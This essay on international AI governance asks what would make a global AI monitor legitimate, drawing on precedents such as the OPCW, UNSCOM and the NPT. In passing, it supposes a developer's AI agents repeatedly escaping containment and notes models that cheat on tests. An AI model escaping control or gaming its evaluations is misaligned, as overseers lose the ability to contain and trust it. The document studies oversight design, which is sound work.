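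Britain's position as a broker is also weakened by AISI's dependence on American companies for access to their models, which the White House has reportedly tried to delay. A British negotiator who pressed Washington hard for inspections would risk losing the access that makes AISI's advice valuable.

Burnham also offered to let other countries use AISI's capabilities and expertise. A small state could accept without waiting for the summit, and ask AISI to test the software its own hospitals use.

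## What would make an international monitor legitimate?

Suppose an international monitor orders an American developer to stop a training run because the developer's AI agents keep escaping. The order raises three separate questions: whether the monitor has the right to give it, whether other governments believe the monitor's evidence, and whether the developer stops.

A monitor can have power over developers without being believed internationally, and vice versa. A monitor run by the US government could compel developers to open their records, but China might not believe its reports. The UN's scientific panel on AI might be widely believed, but it has no power to stop anything.

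Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. Those subject to a legitimate institution have some reason to follow even a rule they think mistaken, as club members do once they have agreed to the club's rules. An AI monitor would need legitimacy because it would sometimes give orders that a government considered wrong. Buchanan and Keohane don't require the institution to be perfectly just, because governments disagree about what justice demands and progress towards it depends on working institutions.

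### Five tests for a monitor

The first test is consent. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. They don't think every government has to sign. A dictatorship that abuses its citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state may sign only because staying out would do it too much harm.

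One democracy's refusal to consent does not by itself make a monitor illegitimate. They argue that a body set up to prevent unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war opposed it. By the same reasoning, American opposition would weaken an AI monitor's claim to legitimacy but would not defeat it, particularly if the aim was to avoid inspection. The test fits China badly, because Chinese consent would add little to a monitor's right to inspect under this theory, yet no inspector could enter a Chinese data centre without it.

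An institution must also meet a minimal moral standard: it must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. A monitor that only counts chips should meet this standard easily, but one that reads logs of what people ask AI systems and gives them to governments that jail their critics might not.

An international monitor provides comparative benefit if it gives people something they could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. A monitor that only reprinted developers' system cards would not provide this benefit. One that saw OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach and warned Australia in August would, because neither Australia's agencies nor foreign testing institutes could have done that.

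An institution has integrity when it does what it promises. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund went easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. An AI monitor would repeat that failure if it inspected a developer in the United Arab Emirates every year but let OpenAI postpone its inspections because the US government objected.

Openness to challenge is the most demanding test of a monitor's legitimacy. Journalists, researchers and campaigners need enough information to dispute whether the monitor follows its rules and whether it answers to the right people. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. If an institution keeps withholding information, outsiders may assume the worst. An AI monitor would have to keep some secrets, and Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to a strong presumption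 of transparency. The monitor could withhold working jailbreaks and still publish its methods, votes and reasons.

An institution can fall short on one of these tests and still be legitimate if it can correct itself and the alternatives are bad enough. This standard helps a new and clumsy monitor, but it is easy to abuse. Anyone who believes that unmonitored AI could kill everybody can use it to excuse almost any failing in the monitor.

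### Pressure on the chemical weapons inspectors

The countries with the leading developers also have most of the experts, chips and money that a monitor would need, so other governments reasonably fear that those countries would control it. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members were unrepresented in seven major earlier AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

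The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has checked compliance with the global ban since 1997, gives some support to the fear that powerful states could control an international monitor. In 2002 the United States accused the OPCW's first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, of mismanagement and pressed members to dismiss him before his term ended. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which might have weakened the American case for war. Members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year, after a successor had taken over, an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages.

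A later dispute concerned the inspectors' findings. In April 2018 an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed more than 40 people. The OPCW reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Leaked documents then showed that two inspectors on the case disagreed with parts of the analysis. One, an engineer, thought two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia and Syria said the leaks proved that the OPCW had distorted its findings to suit Western governments.

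The OPCW's head stood by the report. An inquiry he commissioned concluded in 2020 that the two men had breached confidentiality, but it covered the leak and could not settle the technical argument. A different OPCW team took up that argument. Members had voted in 2018, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation identify attackers as well as weapons. In January 2023 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and gave its reasons for rejecting other explanations. Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected both the finding and the team's right to make one.

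The 2023 report is a much better answer to the engineer's objection, but it came almost four years after the objection became public. When an AI monitor publishes a finding, it should also publish any serious disagreements among its inspectors and its reply to them. Testers already disagree about basic matters such as how to score a model that cheats, so dissent will be common and need not suggest bad faith.

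Voting rules can limit control by a few powerful members. The OPCW's executive council has 41 seats divided among regions: nine for Africa, nine for Asia, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, five for Eastern Europe, ten for Western and similar states, and one that alternates between Asia and Latin America. Important decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so 14 members can block one. Neither the Western group alone nor the United States and China together have enough votes to do so. But the council did not protect Bustani, because members faced pressure that the voting rules didn't cover.

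### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

Governments might also accept that a monitor was fair and still fear that its inspectors were spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and helped expose a secret biological programme. Because Iraq hid so much, UNSCOM depended on intelligence from governments, and many of its inspectors were still paid by the governments that had lent them.

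In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. US officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM intercept Iraqi communications, but said the purpose was to find hidden weapons. People still dispute how much else American agents collected and how much UNSCOM's leaders knew. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, accused Washington of using the commission for its own ends, while UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied for anyone. UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and never went back.

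The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from governments but would not give them information in return. This made the inspectors more credible. They found no evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, but the United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. American investigators later found no stockpiles either.

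The temptation to spy would be greater with AI. An inspector can't carry away a missile factory, but one with access to a model's weights might be able to copy them, and a good training technique may fit on a page. A monitor could reduce the risk by examining evidence on the developer's premises and using jointly designed equipment like that built by Britain and Norway. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can also reject particular inspectors in advance. An AI monitor would need to limit that right, or a government could reject everyone who understood its models.

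Blix's one-way rule may lead governments to share less intelligence, since they get nothing back. The rule is probably still worthwhile. A monitor without some intelligence will miss violations, but developers' home states will shut out a monitor they suspect of passing secrets to rivals.

### Would the rules keep the leaders ahead?

A ban on training runs above a certain size would apply to everyone, but a developer that had already trained a larger model could keep it. The ban might therefore keep countries without such models at a permanent disadvantage.

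The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a similar case. It allows only its five recognised nuclear powers to have nuclear weapons. In return, other members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

The dispute is about whether the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have kept their side of the bargain. They can point to a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Critics answer that the treaty set no deadline, that all five are modernising their weapons, and that most of the reductions came from deals between Washington and Moscow.

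Several measures followed, but none fixed the imbalance. The nuclear powers voluntarily accepted inspections, partly because countries such as West Germany had complained that inspections would burden only their own industries. Members hold a review conference every five years, but the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, but voluntary contributions fund most of this help. An AI agreement should therefore specify amounts and dates for the benefits it promises.

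Governments outside the main AI powers have raised concerns about both safety and access to AI. Signatories of the September appeal, including the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, put more weight on the danger, writing that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that AI was producing an oligopoly of knowledge, and called for a system of governance in which every state has a seat.

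At a summit in Barbados late in 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". She said only governments willing to regulate could rein in the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

A UN vote in November showed how hard it will be to satisfy everyone. A General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft supporting the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) counts 47 abstentions and reports objections from the United States and the European Union. The Russian site 72news.ru counts 42 abstentions and reports that Brazil, India and China voted in favour. According to the Russian outlet CNews, Russia's deputy envoy said Western states had particularly resisted the parts on sharing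 technology and helping developing countries. This is one side's account, and the vote was about UN discussions, not inspections. Still, a monitor that offered most countries inspections but no technology would probably struggle to win their support.

These countries could lose access to AI models even without a monitor. Washington's June order left users everywhere without two Anthropic models for 18 days (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). An agreement could at least require a home state to give notice before cutting off foreign hospitals or security teams.

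### Misuse of the monitor's powers

A monitor that could see what every large data centre was running would have power that nobody has now. A government might use the monitor to identify a dissident group's computing, or to delay a foreign competitor's next model by accusing the competitor of breaking the rules. If an agreement allowed members to use force, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does as a last resort, a false finding could help start a war.

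In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and American and British bombing began the next day. Critics accused him of coordinating the report with Washington, which he denied. Russia and China condemned the strikes, which the Security Council had not specifically authorised. Inspectors cannot stop governments from citing their findings, but an agreement can require a separate vote before anyone acts on them.

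The chemical weapons treaty has a good rule for abusive accusations. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which has no right to refuse. The executive council can cancel the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) consider the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers unrelated to the accusation, but it must try to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

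Nobody used the procedure in the treaty's first 25 years, so it is hard to know how well it would work under pressure. For AI, the developer should have to preserve its files as soon as it receives the demand, not 12 hours later.

National governments can abuse such powers too. Biometric Update observes that the American order in June raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could get the order reviewed. An international monitor with a quick appeals panel would give developers and foreign users more protection than they had then.

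### Starting without the United States and China

The United States objects to a monitor on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (Anews, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He argued that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for them and that other countries should regulate it for their own people. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

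This is a serious argument about democracy, but it leaves out people abroad. Australians can't vote in American elections, even when an American AI agent enters their government's website. Buchanan and Keohane think that democracies tend to disregard foreigners' legitimate interests, and that correcting this is one of the main purposes of international institutions.

China objects to who makes the rules. At the same meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua. He said AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). In another debate, Elbalad News reported, he defended every state's right to use technology for peaceful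 purposes, in language close to the nuclear treaty's. He spoke in general terms and did not explain in either speech why China had not signed the September appeal, which also asked for a body built through the UN. China has also promoted its own AI cooperation organisation, based in Shanghai.

Waiting for both the United States and China to agree to a monitor would avoid creating one that can't enter the most important laboratories, and might avoid hardening their opposition. But their demands conflict, since the United States rejects global governance of AI and China wants the UN at its centre. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes their bilateral agreement as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Other countries could wait for years and then receive rules that the United States and China had written for them.

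The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency only in 1984, 27 years after the agency was created, and China and France both stayed out of the non-proliferation treaty until 1992. The system worked without them, though imperfectly. But the two largest nuclear powers belonged from the start, whereas an AI monitor would lack both of the largest AI powers.

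A monitor without them would have to rely on access to its members' markets as leverage. President Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to get market access, and said 18 heads of state and government had signed, more than appeared on the lists published in November. That pressure might make developers keep logs and report incidents, but it would not get foreign inspectors into an American laboratory if the White House objected.

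Starting with a limited monitor seems better than waiting. It could collect incident reports in a shared record, pay for tests of models its members use, and train inspectors, all without permission from governments that have not joined. It should not certify that a model is safe when it has only the access a customer has. Its founders should also promise to reopen the voting rules when the United States or China applies to join, because neither is likely to accept rules it did not help write.

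### Rules that answer the objections

Most of the objections call for different rules, and a monitor could get one right and still fail on another.

| Matter | Possible rule | Objection it mainly answers | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting | Regional seats, a two-thirds majority and no vetoes | Leading states would control it | Fourteen of 41 members could still block action |
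| Funding | No member pays more than a tenth; a reserve covers one year's costs | Leading states would control it | Other members pay more |
| Staffing | The monitor employs its own inspectors, who may not report to governments | Inspectors would spy | Some may have secret loyalties |
| Appeals | An independent panel can quickly stop an inspection that exceeds the monitor's powers | The monitor would abuse its powers | Evidence may vanish unless the developer must preserve it |
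| Publication | The monitor publishes methods, votes, refusals and inspectors' dissents | Leading states would control it; the monitor would abuse its powers | Some details may help attackers |
| Access to benefits | Members get tests, training and defensive use of models by fixed dates | Rules would keep the leaders ahead | Home states may block access to models |

The funding rule matters because it determines how much income the monitor would lose if one country refused to pay. Under the UN's current scale of contributions, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. If an AI monitor used the same scale, either country could cut its income by about a fifth. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2011 after members admitted Palestine.

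The rule on staffing will be the hardest to keep. Leading developers can pay far more than an international organisation, so a monitor may have to borrow experts from governments or companies, as UNSCOM did. It could begin by setting aside part of its budget to train inspectors from countries with no leading developer. These inspectors would take years to replace the borrowed experts, but their countries would then have people who had seen the evidence themselves.
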